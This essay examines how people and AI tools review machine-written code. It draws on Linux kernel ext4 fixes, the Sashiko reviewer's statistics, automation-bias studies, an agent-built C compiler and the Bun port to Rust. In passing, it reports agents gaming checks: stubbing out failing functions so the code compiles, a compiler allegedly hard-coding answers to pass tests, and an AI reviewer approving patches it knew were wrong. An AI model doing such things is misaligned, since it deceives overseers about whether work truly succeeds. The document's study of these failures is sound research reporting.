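But somebody also has to confirm that the tests check the right things, and the tests had roughly ten times as many lines as everything else. Linux Stans quotes no evidence that these tests were poor, but it mentions readers' concern that AI can write tests that pass for the wrong reasons. For example, a test of the change that records failed writes might simulate a disk error and check only that the function returns, so it would pass whether or not ext4 reported the error. A reviewer who saw a long list of passing tests might trust the fix more than if there had been none.

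Torvalds's experiment with the page cache shows that tests can miss a serious fault. An LLM wrote the code and the test programs, and also reviewed the work. In Torvalds's benchmark, the change roughly tripled how fast eight threads could read one file. Reviewers then found a race, a fault that appears only when two threads act in an unlucky order, and Torvalds handed the work to another developer. Ordinary tests often miss races because the unlucky order may not occur while they run. This is a single case, and the patches probably received more attention than most because Torvalds is famous.

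### Timing as a control

A rule about timing is much easier to apply than a rule about quality, because Torvalds can tell that a patch is late without reading it. If the release came out on December 20, as planned, changes from the 7.4 merge window would get about seven weeks of public testing, while the ext4 changes, due in the release candidate of November 29, would get three.

Torvalds prefers to receive patches early, although the timing doesn't reduce their number. He called the record merge window that closed on November 1 a good sign, because he was much happier to get the AI-triggered work then than as late fixes.

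The size of a late request is a poor guide to its risk. Half of the last release candidate of Linux 7.3 was tests, mostly for a few small fixes to how the kernel attaches filesystems. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3-rc7 Released With Linux 7.3 Hopefully Out Next Weekend* quotes Torvalds saying that nothing in it seemed a reason for delay. In the ext4 request, the tests caused the merge conflicts, but the 3,500 lines that weren't tests were the most likely to cause data loss. Removing the tests, as Ts'o offered to do, would have made the request much smaller but left nearly all of that risk.

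Holding the fixes until the next merge window would also have had a drawback, because users would have waited roughly two more months for the data-loss fix in a standard release. That delay seems acceptable for a bug that hardly anyone has encountered, but not for one that attackers have just learned about, so a maintainer still has to judge which fixes are urgent. The three changes that only made ext4 faster clearly were not.

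Torvalds has enforced the timing rule more firmly before. In mid-2025 he refused a late request for another filesystem, bcachefs, whose developers had presented a new feature as a bug fix. He objected to the ext4 code on similar grounds, but by the end of the argument, keeping it was the easiest option.

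## Tests of human and AI reviewers

Torvalds objected to the late ext4 fixes because he expected some of them to be wrong. Researchers can measure how often reviewers notice wrong fixes by giving people or models code with known faults and counting the faults they find. Most of these tests use small programs, or models that their makers have since replaced, and hardly any give people and models the same code. One test, of an AI reviewer called Sashiko, uses real kernel patches.

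### How Sashiko reads a patch

Google engineers built Sashiko, an AI system that reviews changes to the Linux kernel. Gushchin (2026) announced in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that it was reviewing every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project. Gushchin and his colleagues wrote most of Sashiko with an AI coding tool.

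The project's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, lists 11 stages. Each of the first seven looks for a different kind of problem. Suppose a patch makes a network driver reserve memory for an incoming message but return early, without releasing the memory, if the message is too short. The first stage checks the patch's purpose and whether its design makes sense. The second compares the code with the submitter's description. The third follows every path through the code, including the early return. The fourth checks memory and other resources, so it should detect the leak. The next three cover locking, security and the driver's handling of its hardware.

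The last four stages decide what to report. The third and fourth stages may both have found the leak, so stage eight merges duplicates. Another stage may have dismissed the leak, perhaps assuming that some other function releases the memory. Stage nine checks such conflicts against the code and drops any concern the code doesn't support. Stage ten checks the remaining concerns again and rates their severity, and the last stage writes them up as a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines. Sashiko may still miss a bug that it found in an earlier review of the same patch.

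### A test on 1,000 missed bugs

Gushchin collected 1,000 recent bugs from "Fixes:" lines, which kernel developers use to name the change that introduced a bug. He did not filter out the hard ones. Sashiko detected 53% of the 1,000 bugs, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He credits the improvement to better models, a better sequence of stages and better instructions for particular parts of the kernel.

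Sashiko's 53% detection rate doesn't show whether it catches more bugs than human reviewers do, because human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs in the sample. The documentation nevertheless concludes that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. If human reviewers caught 800 of 1,000 bugs in new patches, Sashiko would catch 106 of the 200 they missed, at the same 53% rate. Nobody has tested it on bugs that human reviewers catch. If it caught half of the other 800, its total would be 506, far fewer than the human reviewers caught. If it caught 90% of them, its total would be 826, slightly more than the human reviewers caught.

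The test is much better evidence of what Sashiko can add to human review. In the same example, 200 bugs would have reached users without it and 94 with it, if somebody acted on every correct report. That is a large benefit for a project as short of reviewers as Linux. The sample leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder for a model to find, too.

The 53% may be too low or too high. One estimate is that 15% to 20% of "Fixes:" lines name the wrong change. If so, some of the patches Sashiko reviewed didn't contain the bug it was supposed to find. Only 800 to 850 bugs would then have been findable, and 530 successes would be 62% to 66%. Gushchin also points out that some of the bugs, such as obscure build failures, are nearly impossible to see by reading code. However, if the model's training data included some of the fixes, it may have reproduced those answers from training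 instead of finding the bugs by analyzing the code.

### False alarms

The 53% detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a tool that raised every possible objection to every patch would find nearly all the bugs. The documentation describes most false positives as a gray area and puts them "well within 20% range", though that figure could mean two very different things.

Suppose developers send 1,000 patches, 100 of which contain a bug, and Sashiko catches 53 of those. If 20% of its reports are false, the 53 correct reports make up the other 80%, so there are about 13 false alarms. If Sashiko instead wrongly flags 20% of the 900 clean patches, there are 180 false alarms.

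| | 20% of reports are false | 20% of clean patches draw a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 53 | 53 |
| False alarms | 13 | 180 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 80% | 23% |

The documentation supports the first reading, that the estimate is the share of reports that are false. The estimate comes from "limited manual reviews", in which people judged whether Sashiko's output was right. Measuring the second rate would have required a set of patches known to be clean, and Gushchin was still asking for one in the announcement. Stoakes replied that he doubted the kernel had any perfect commits.

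Readers would need the missing rate, the share of clean patches that Sashiko flags, to predict how it would perform on other patches. Suppose that rate is 20%, and a careful team submits 1,000 patches, 20 of which contain bugs. Sashiko would make about 11 correct reports and 196 false ones, so a maintainer would have to read about 19 reports to find each real bug.

Figures from the memory management subsystem suggest more noise than the first reading implies. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, an April 2026 analysis by a Microsoft engineer who works on Linux, covers 406 patch series sent to the subsystem's mailing list. Sashiko reported at least one issue in 252 reviews, equivalent to about 62% of the series. A series can contain many patches, and some comments were minor, so this doesn't show that most of the reports were wrong. But the rate is far higher than the 66 reports per 1,000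 patches in the first column.

Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of memory-management review, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment. A review with one correct comment and several wrong ones counts as a hit, but the submitter has to investigate every comment. If every review had two comments, each with the same independent chance of being right, a 60% hit rate would mean that about 37% of comments were right.

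Even correct comments can leave submitters with work on bugs they didn't introduce. The Microsoft engineer sorted 466 comments by their wording and found that 72% were about the patch itself, 12% about how it interacted with existing code, and 9% about older bugs nearby. Comments about older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up more than a quarter of the text on average. Someone who sends a small fix may therefore learn about a memory leak that another person introduced years ago, and feel obliged to deal with it. The kernel benefits if they do, but the extra work may discourage the next submitter from changing that file.

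Maintainers who have used Sashiko disagree about how useful it is. In March, Stoakes thought it was too noisy for its reviews to be sent by email, but planned to fix some bugs it had found in his own patches. By May, Ts'o reported that the ext4 developers had tried sending the reviews only to each patch's author and maintainer, had found the false positives tolerable, and would now copy the reviews to their public list. That month, Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained that the tool produced so much "useless noise" that he would reject any review tag from it. They may all be right about the parts of the kernel they work on, because Sashiko has good instructions for some parts and hardly any for others.

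### Planted faults and shared mistakes

When researchers plant bugs in code, they know what a reviewer should find. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers read five short Python functions, each with one bug. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on how much subject knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to calculate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the model flagged an assumption that the data was sorted, but missed the actual bug and labeled the code correct. A panel of four models from three families had the same range of detection rates over 100 runs. Five functions are too few to establish a general rate, but the need for subject knowledge matters for kernel drivers, where the correct behavior is often described in a hardware manual and not in the code.

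A model can also identify a fault and approve the patch anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Of the reviews that passed a wrong patch, 163 named a specific concern about how the code worked and 106 raised no concern. The smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high-effort setting and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the missing behavior as optional. A maintainer who read the comments, rather than merging every patch that passed, would have had a chance to stop those 16.

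*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) studied AI-written changes that AI reviewers had checked. It could not test whether author and reviewer miss the same errors, because the public records don't show which models took part or which changes were faulty. It proposes planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the author's model, a related model and an unrelated one. Until someone runs that test, the best evidence is Nogueira and colleagues' finding that separate programs from one model tend to fail together. Their finding is also a reason for caution about the paired AI reviewers used in the rewrite of Bun, a JavaScript runtime.

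### Two places to put an AI review

Sashiko's instructions started from prompts that Chris Mason wrote for finding regressions. According to Airlie, Mason tested the prompts by running them on old patches that later needed fixing and checking whether the model pointed out the original mistake.

The prompts begin with a checklist of which further instructions the model should load, so for a networking patch it also loads advice on networking. In his introduction to the prompts, *review prompts*, Mason prioritized reducing false positives over finding every bug, because developers had to find the output useful before anyone made it a routine check. According to Gushchin, Mason improved the BPF prompts by manually going through developers' replies to the AI reviews.

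Large patches were a problem because the model had to keep rereading the whole change. Mason (2026), in *[RFC] AI review prompt updates*, split the work into separate tasks. A script first lists the functions and data types a patch modifies, and which functions call which. The model then reviews the patch in pieces, searches old mailing-list discussions, checks the "Fixes:" line and writes a final report. Mason found that this caught more bugs and often cost less, but he gave no counts.

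Mason's prompts tell the model to look for bugs in a patch but "don't try to decide if the thesis behind a patch is correct." He added one exception, for patches that respond to reports from syzkaller, a kernel fuzzer. With these patches, the model also checks that the reported bug is real. For most other patches, a person still has to decide whether the kernel needs the change.

The networking and BPF developers use these prompts for reviews on their mailing lists, and NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally* explains how submitters can run the same review before sending a patch. The model writes its findings as an email reply. A submitter can then correct a mistake before a maintainer spends time on it, but the maintainer may read the AI's opinion before forming their own.

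In his post *drm subsystem AI patch review* (2026), Airlie explains that he put the AI reviews of graphics patches on a separate public list to avoid cluttering the main list, at least at first. A model reviews each series as a whole and then patch by patch. Submitters may ignore the reviews, and human reviewers need not look at them. In the SE Radio interview *Dave Airlie on Linux Kernel Maintenance* (2026), he said he also keeps the reviews as a record. If a regression appears months later, he can check whether the AI had warned about it. If he keeps finding such warnings, he will press people harder to read the reviews.

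Airlie's arrangement is less useful for catching bugs today, because the AI's warnings can't prevent bugs if nobody reads them, but it is better for finding out how good the AI is. People review the graphics patches without having to see the AI's comments, so he could later compare what the reviewers and the AI each caught on the same patches. That comparison was not possible in the Sashiko test.

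Neither arrangement lets an AI review replace a human one. Parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in each change, and in May one of its developers insisted that both must be human. Kozlowski's complaint was partly that Sashiko had been adding review tags that he thought only a person could give.

### Reading code after an AI has reviewed it

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing an AI's review first affects human reviewers. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small Python or Java programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers reviewed some programs on their own. For others, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written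 but presented as the work of an AI.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its comments. They mostly looked at the places it had pointed to, whereas developers working alone commented on a much wider variety of places. They reported more minor problems than those working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. They saved no time, even with the perfect review, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

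GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the finding that it didn't help with serious problems is probably out of date. The change in where people looked is more likely to last, because it also happened with the perfect review. If an AI review lists three faults in a memory-management patch and misses a fourth elsewhere, a maintainer who starts from the list is less likely to look there.

This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research that distinguishes accepting wrong advice from missing problems that the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. Labeling data is much simpler than reviewing a kernel patch,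 but rejecting an AI's verdict on a patch also takes more work than accepting it.

People rely less on an AI if they have to decide before they see its answer. A maintainer could apply this by reading a patch and writing down any concerns before opening the AI review. Airlie's separate list makes that easy. But the maintainer then spends time finding faults that the AI would have reported anyway, which is hard to justify for a trivial driver fix but reasonable for the code that keeps programs' memory apart.

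In this research, explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. A program that triggers the reported bug should therefore help a maintainer more than a well-written paragraph about why the bug exists.

### The time to read a million lines

In the same experiment, the developers completed 72 reviews of the 12 programs, which averaged about 250 lines, in a little over 50 hours, including the time to write their comments. They therefore reviewed roughly 18,000 lines in total, at no more than about 360 lines an hour.

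At that rate, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read a million lines. At 20 hours a week, as in the earlier example of three kernel reviewers, that would take 139 weeks, or more than two and a half years with no weeks off. Reading all of Linux, which has nearly 42 million lines, would take the same person more than a century.

A real audit of a trusted component would probably be slower. Tufano and colleagues chose short programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, that any experienced developer could keep in mind at once and understand without special knowledge. In a kernel, a line that releases memory may be correct only because of a lock taken in another file. If such dependencies halve the reading rate, a million lines would take more than five years. By then developers would have changed much of the code, so the auditor would have to reread the parts they read first.

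Adding readers reduces the calendar time but not the total work. Fifty people reading 20 hours a week could read a million lines in about three weeks, but someone would still have to look for faults that depend on two parts read by different people.

### When people know that an AI wrote the code

Reviewers can spend longer on a piece of code without reading it more closely. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before modern coding models existed, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. Any difference in how people read the passage came from the label.

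Participants looked at labeled code for longer, especially when it was complex. The label added about five seconds to an average of 15 for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped between points, since short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label made no difference to the length of the jumps, although many participants said they read the labeled code more thoroughly.

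The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many faults the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. It may have, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. But that is a correlation, and better reviewers may have known where to look.

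Participants' expectations of AI also affected what they looked for. One test manager expected fewer logical errors from AI than from people, and paid little attention to the labeled code unless there was time to spare. Participants with less trust in AI concentrated on the logic of its code. A label can therefore make some reviewers more careful and others less so. This complicates the argument over the kernel's Assisted-by tag, because maintainers who asked for it assumed that knowing about AI use would improve their reviews.

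The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some treated it as a requirement and repeatedly checked the code against it. Others used it to understand the code's purpose. A cover letter that quotes the main instructions could help reviewers in both ways, unlike a one-word tag.

### Whether maintainers accept machine-written patches

Human reviewers don't decide consistently whether to accept a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three Python projects to review patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches included 296 written by AI, 265 of which had passed the automated tests of a widely used coding benchmark.

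The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these and wanted changes to the other 15 or so. Most of these disagreements with the original decisions were probably about details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptance. Still, whether a patch is accepted can depend on who reviews it.

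METR used the 68% as its standard, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. By that measure, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

The level found in the study is now out of date, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models also could not revise a patch after criticism, as a human submitter would. But the study is good evidence that a patch can pass tests without deserving acceptance. Ts'o plans to check AI-generated ext4 fixes partly with tests, and how well that works depends on how often this happens.

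Projects on GitHub now accept agents' changes more often than other changes, and less careful review is one possible reason. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share without human review was close to the steady rate for human-written changes, about 14%, which is some evidence that people have not simply stopped reviewing agents' changes.

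However, the person who started the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' changes, compared with 21.5% for human changes. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that person counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that person counts as the author. In another study, Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less as they get used to agents. None of these figures measures how carefully anyone read the code, and all of them count a maintainer who only glanced at a change as a reviewer.

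### A theory built from 3,100 documents

Agarwal and colleagues decided that they needed other evidence to explain such data, so they studied what programmers had written about reviewing AI-generated code. In July 2026 they published a theory based on blog posts, articles and Reddit threads.

The researchers first collected 38,709 documents. They used a language model to filter out those that weren't really about code review and kept only documents from 2025 and 2026, which left about 9,100. They then drew a random sample of 3,100. Three AI coders read the sample and attached short labels to passages, supporting each label with a word-for-word quotation. The researchers told one coder to be neutral, one to look for ways that AI harms review, and one to look for ways that it helps. The coders produced 4,838 labels from 2,669 of the documents.

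The researchers built the theory from these labels largely by hand. It has 26 factors, such as review load and reviewer skill, and 67 links between them. For 64 of the links, the theory specifies whether an increase in one factor raises or lowers the other. The other three are contested, and their direction depends on circumstances.

Most of the paths depend on how closely people read the code. AI produces more code, so each reviewer has more to read and reads it less closely. The code also looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious. Since no person worked out the design, a reviewer often has nobody to ask why the code was written that way. Reviewers who only skim learn less about the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. Over several years, a kernel subsystem could lose its expertise this way even if none of its maintainers left.

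The theory also covers rules about what people must review. When every change needs human approval, every change has to wait for it, so requiring approval only for risky changes can make the rest faster. Linux's AI rules don't distinguish risky changes from others.

All of this is evidence of what programmers think, which may be wrong. People who write publicly about AI tend to be early adopters with strong views, and some sell review tools. One quotation includes a claim that CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, caught 82% of planted bugs, but the study did not test the tool. AI may also have written some of the documents. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that another team might have drawn different links from the same labels.

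The theory is most useful as a list of claims to test, such as the claim that people who are suspicious of AI code read it more closely and so find more faults. The eye-tracking experiment supports only part of this claim, since people spent longer on code they believed an AI had written but did not read it in more detail. To test the rest, an experiment could use the same labels and planted faults, and count how many faults people find.

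## A compiler and a runtime written by AI agents

The programs in those experiments took a reviewer an hour or less to read, but in 2026 teams of AI agents wrote software that would take one person months or years to read. Anthropic used agents to write a C compiler in February and to port the JavaScript runtime Bun to a new language in May. In September GitHub described a similar rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agents. Most public information about how people checked this code comes from the engineers who ran the projects, and they work for companies that sell AI coding tools.

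### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work together to write a C compiler in Rust that could compile the Linux kernel. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, required the compiler to be compatible with GCC, optimize its output, support several families of processor and use no outside libraries. He also specified a few internal features, such as the form in which the compiler holds a program while optimizing it, and left the rest of the design to the agents. Each agent worked in a loop. It chose its own task, claimed it by writing a small file in a shared repository, merged its finished work with the other agents' work and started again in a fresh session.

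Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because an agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it is the wrong one. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Left alone, an agent would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, which let it see when it had broken something, but different agents got different samples, so together they covered all the tests. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so Carlini added continuous integration with stricter rules against changes that broke existing code.

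### GCC as a reference

This arrangement worked while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux is one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini used GCC to locate the faults. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again.

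Suppose the new compiler compiles 1,024 of the kernel's files and miscompiles one of them. The script switches half of those files back to GCC. If the kernel now works, the bad file is in the half that was switched, and if the kernel still fails, it is in the other half. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 files to one. Agents that start from different random selections find different bugs, so they can work in parallel again. A few faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those took a further search through pairs.

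The method depends on the kernel visibly failing. If the compiler mistranslated a permission check so that it always allowed access, the kernel would still start and run programs normally, and the search for the miscompiled file would never begin. A successful start is therefore good evidence that the compiler handles ordinary code, but only weak evidence that the kernel still enforces its access restrictions.

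### What the compiler could not do

The finished compiler built a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled SQLite, PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler still relied on GCC in places. An x86 PC starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 KB for the code that runs there. The compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it calls GCC for that step. The agents had begun an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, but these were buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. A hidden fault in those GCC binaries could therefore have affected the result.

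With all its optimizations on, the new compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these gaps, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked, and he concluded that Opus 4.6 was near its limit. The Bun port used a much stronger model three months later, so that limit is out of date.

Carlini doesn't describe reviewing the Rust code, though he evidently looked at some of it, since he calls it reasonable but far below an expert's. His job used to be breaking into companies' software, and he writes that he is uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never personally checked.

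### The charge that it was fitted to its tests

Anthropic published the compiler's source code and history, so other people could read them. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created LLVM and its C compiler Clang, compares the compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

The first major commit contained the basic architecture, which closely followed LLVM and GCC. Any LLVM developer would recognize its internal operations. Lattner thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of both compilers into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang, but he found nothing new in the design. Most of it came from the people who had built the earlier compilers.

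His main criticism was that several design choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than at handling C in general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its tests, and thought its bug tracker confirmed this. Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment* summarizes the review as finding that the compiler "hard codes things to pass tests". Leonardo de Moura, who created the Lean proof checker, has also claimed that the compiler was fitted to its tests.

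In the crudest case, a test divides 7 by 2 and expects 3, and the compiler passes because the answer 3 is hard-coded. In a subtler case, the compiler might divide correctly for every kind of number in the test suite but wrongly for other kinds. Programs written after the agents finished the compiler can expose either fault, while more tests from the same suite can't.

### Random programs

The compiler researcher John Regehr (2026) leads the group that built Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs. Someone had already tested the new compiler with both and reported that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

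YARPGen computes in advance what each program it generates should print, so wrong output is easy to recognize. Csmith doesn't, so its users rely on differential testing. They compile each program with two or more compilers and investigate any difference in what the compiled versions print.

Regehr ran YARPGen and the new compiler in a loop. Whenever he found a miscompilation, he used another tool to cut the program down to a few lines, then asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. One shortened program divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, which should give 1,119,164,001 when rounded down. The dividend fits in 32 bits if the compiler treats it as unsigned, meaning never negative. A compiler that treats the same 32 bits as signed will read them as −937,475,291 and get −312,491,763. Several of the bugs Regehr found came from confusing signed and unsigned numbers in this way.

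After 11 fixes, an overnight YARPGen run of about 200,000 programs found no miscompilations. Regehr then tested the compiler on about 200,000 programs from Csmith, and it compiled all of them correctly too.

The Csmith result is more informative because Regehr had not used Csmith to find any of the 11 bugs. If the agents had fitted the compiler tightly to its original tests, a different generator should have kept finding new bugs. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the design could not handle C in general. So Lattner and de Moura were right about the published compiler, which got 5% to 14% of random programs wrong, but Lattner was probably too pessimistic about the design, since fixing 11 bugs made such a difference.

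By the usual statistical rule, 200,000 tests without a failure make a failure rate above about 1 in 67,000 unlikely, but only for programs like the ones tested, and both generators use only part of C. Regehr expects more bugs outside that part. He describes the 11 bugs as the mistakes of someone who had not read the C standard carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found bugs of that kind in GCC. In GCC and LLVM, random testing finds most faults in the optimizers, and the new compiler hardly optimizes.

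Nobody seems to have read the repairs closely. Regehr judged them by whether they worked, and wrote, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." He did discard one of Codex's attempts, because the test program behind it broke the rules of C and so had no correct output. Codex had tried to fix a fault that didn't exist, and catching this required someone who could tell that the test was invalid.

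### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, and its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner started writing Bun in the Zig programming language in 2021. Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025.

Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he was tired of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers release memory by hand, while the JavaScript engine inside Bun releases its own automatically. Wherever Zig code and the engine interact, a programmer can release memory twice, too early or never. Safe Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that uses memory after releasing it.

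Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to port it, and that Bun's development could not pause for that long. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the port took 11 days in May 2026. As many as 64 agents worked at once, and the model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines.

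The most important human decision was to keep Bun's existing design. Sumner wanted the Rust to look like a mechanical translation of the Zig and planned to improve it later. The Zig code already defined what Bun should do, so the agents only had to decide how to express each piece in Rust.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a porting guide. Agents then went through every field of every data structure and proposed how long its memory had to last, since Rust requires this information and Zig does not. Other agents reviewed the proposals, and the results went into a second reference document. Sumner read over these documents himself. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

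For the first few days none of the code ran. The agents translated everything, worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, got simple commands to start, and then began on the tests.

### One author and two reviewers

For each task, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong and find out why. During the translation, they also compared each file with the Zig original and the two reference documents. Sumner separated the roles because he thinks an agent, like a person, is biased toward getting its own code accepted.

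He gives an example of a bug this caught. The new code passed a pipe, a channel between two programs, to a C library to close. The library keeps the pipe's address, finishes closing the pipe a moment later and then releases its memory. But Rust had already released that memory automatically when the block of code ended. The library would have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe, and then released it a second time. The code compiled without errors because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with an address. The fix was to stop Rust from releasing the memory, so that only the library would.

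A reviewer who never sees the author's argument can't be persuaded by it, and this probably explains some of the method's success. Withholding the argument doesn't help when the author and reviewers share a misconception, which is a real risk here because all of them were copies of Claude.

### Fixing the process

When the agents made a mistake, Sumner's rule was to change the instructions that had produced it rather than repair the code by hand. About two minutes into the full translation, for instance, several agents sharing one copy of the repository began undoing each other's work with version-control commands, so he had the instructions changed to forbid those commands.

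A more serious problem arose when Sumner asked for every part of Bun to compile. Some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones that compiled. Others wrote workarounds, with long comments to justify them. Sumner added an instruction for reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both practices stopped within a few hours.

The rule makes sense at this scale because an agent that misunderstands something about Rust will probably make the same mistake in many files, and correcting one file leaves the mistake in the others. But the rule only helps with mistakes that somebody notices. Sumner could notice the empty functions because there were many of them, whereas a single wrong number in one file produces no pattern.

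### What Sumner read

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for signs of trouble. He reviewed the final change mainly by checking whether the reviewers were catching real differences between the Zig and Rust versions and enforcing the guides. He also read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side.

He doesn't estimate how much, but it can't have been most of the code. At the 360 lines an hour from Tufano and colleagues' experiment, someone who read day and night for 11 days would cover about 95,000 of the million lines. A faithful translation of familiar code is easier to read than a stranger's program, but even someone who read three times as fast for 12 hours a day would have covered only about 14%. He couldn't have followed the work commit by commit either, since the agents made 695 commits in the busiest hour, about one every five seconds.

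The rest of the checking depended on Bun's test suite. The suite was unusually suitable because it was written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one. On Linux it ran about 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Before merging the port, Sumner waited until everything passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands himself. When he merged the code, he did not yet consider it ready for release.

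Sumner writes that the team skipped or deleted no tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' complaint that someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both can be true, and an alteration can be legitimate. One test checked that Bun gave an error when reading a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so the test failed because Bun had improved. Someone would have to review the other alterations one at a time to find out whether they were also legitimate.

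### Two regressions that passed the tests

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. He said that before the merge, two AI reviewers had gone over every line and the whole test suite had passed. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

One involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if something the programmer assumed is false. Bun's development server keeps a record of files so that it can reload them when they change. A single line of the Zig code added a file to this record and asserted that the file had landed in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program works out what is inside the brackets before calling it, and therefore always added the file.

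The agents translated `assert` as `debug_assert!`, which Rust programmers use for checks that matter only during development. Rust removes these checks from release builds, along with any code inside the brackets. Bun therefore added the file only in debug builds, and in release builds, reloading a changed file failed with an error for some projects that used the React library.

A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen two nearly identical lines. To catch the fault, they would have needed to know this detail of Rust and notice that the expression being checked had a side effect. Once someone understands the mistake, they can search the codebase for similar assertions, which takes far less time than reading all the code.

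The other regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows in blocks. Each block held 2,048 names in the Zig version but 64 in the Rust version, a number described in a comment as a stand-in until a later phase of the port. This lowered the most names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

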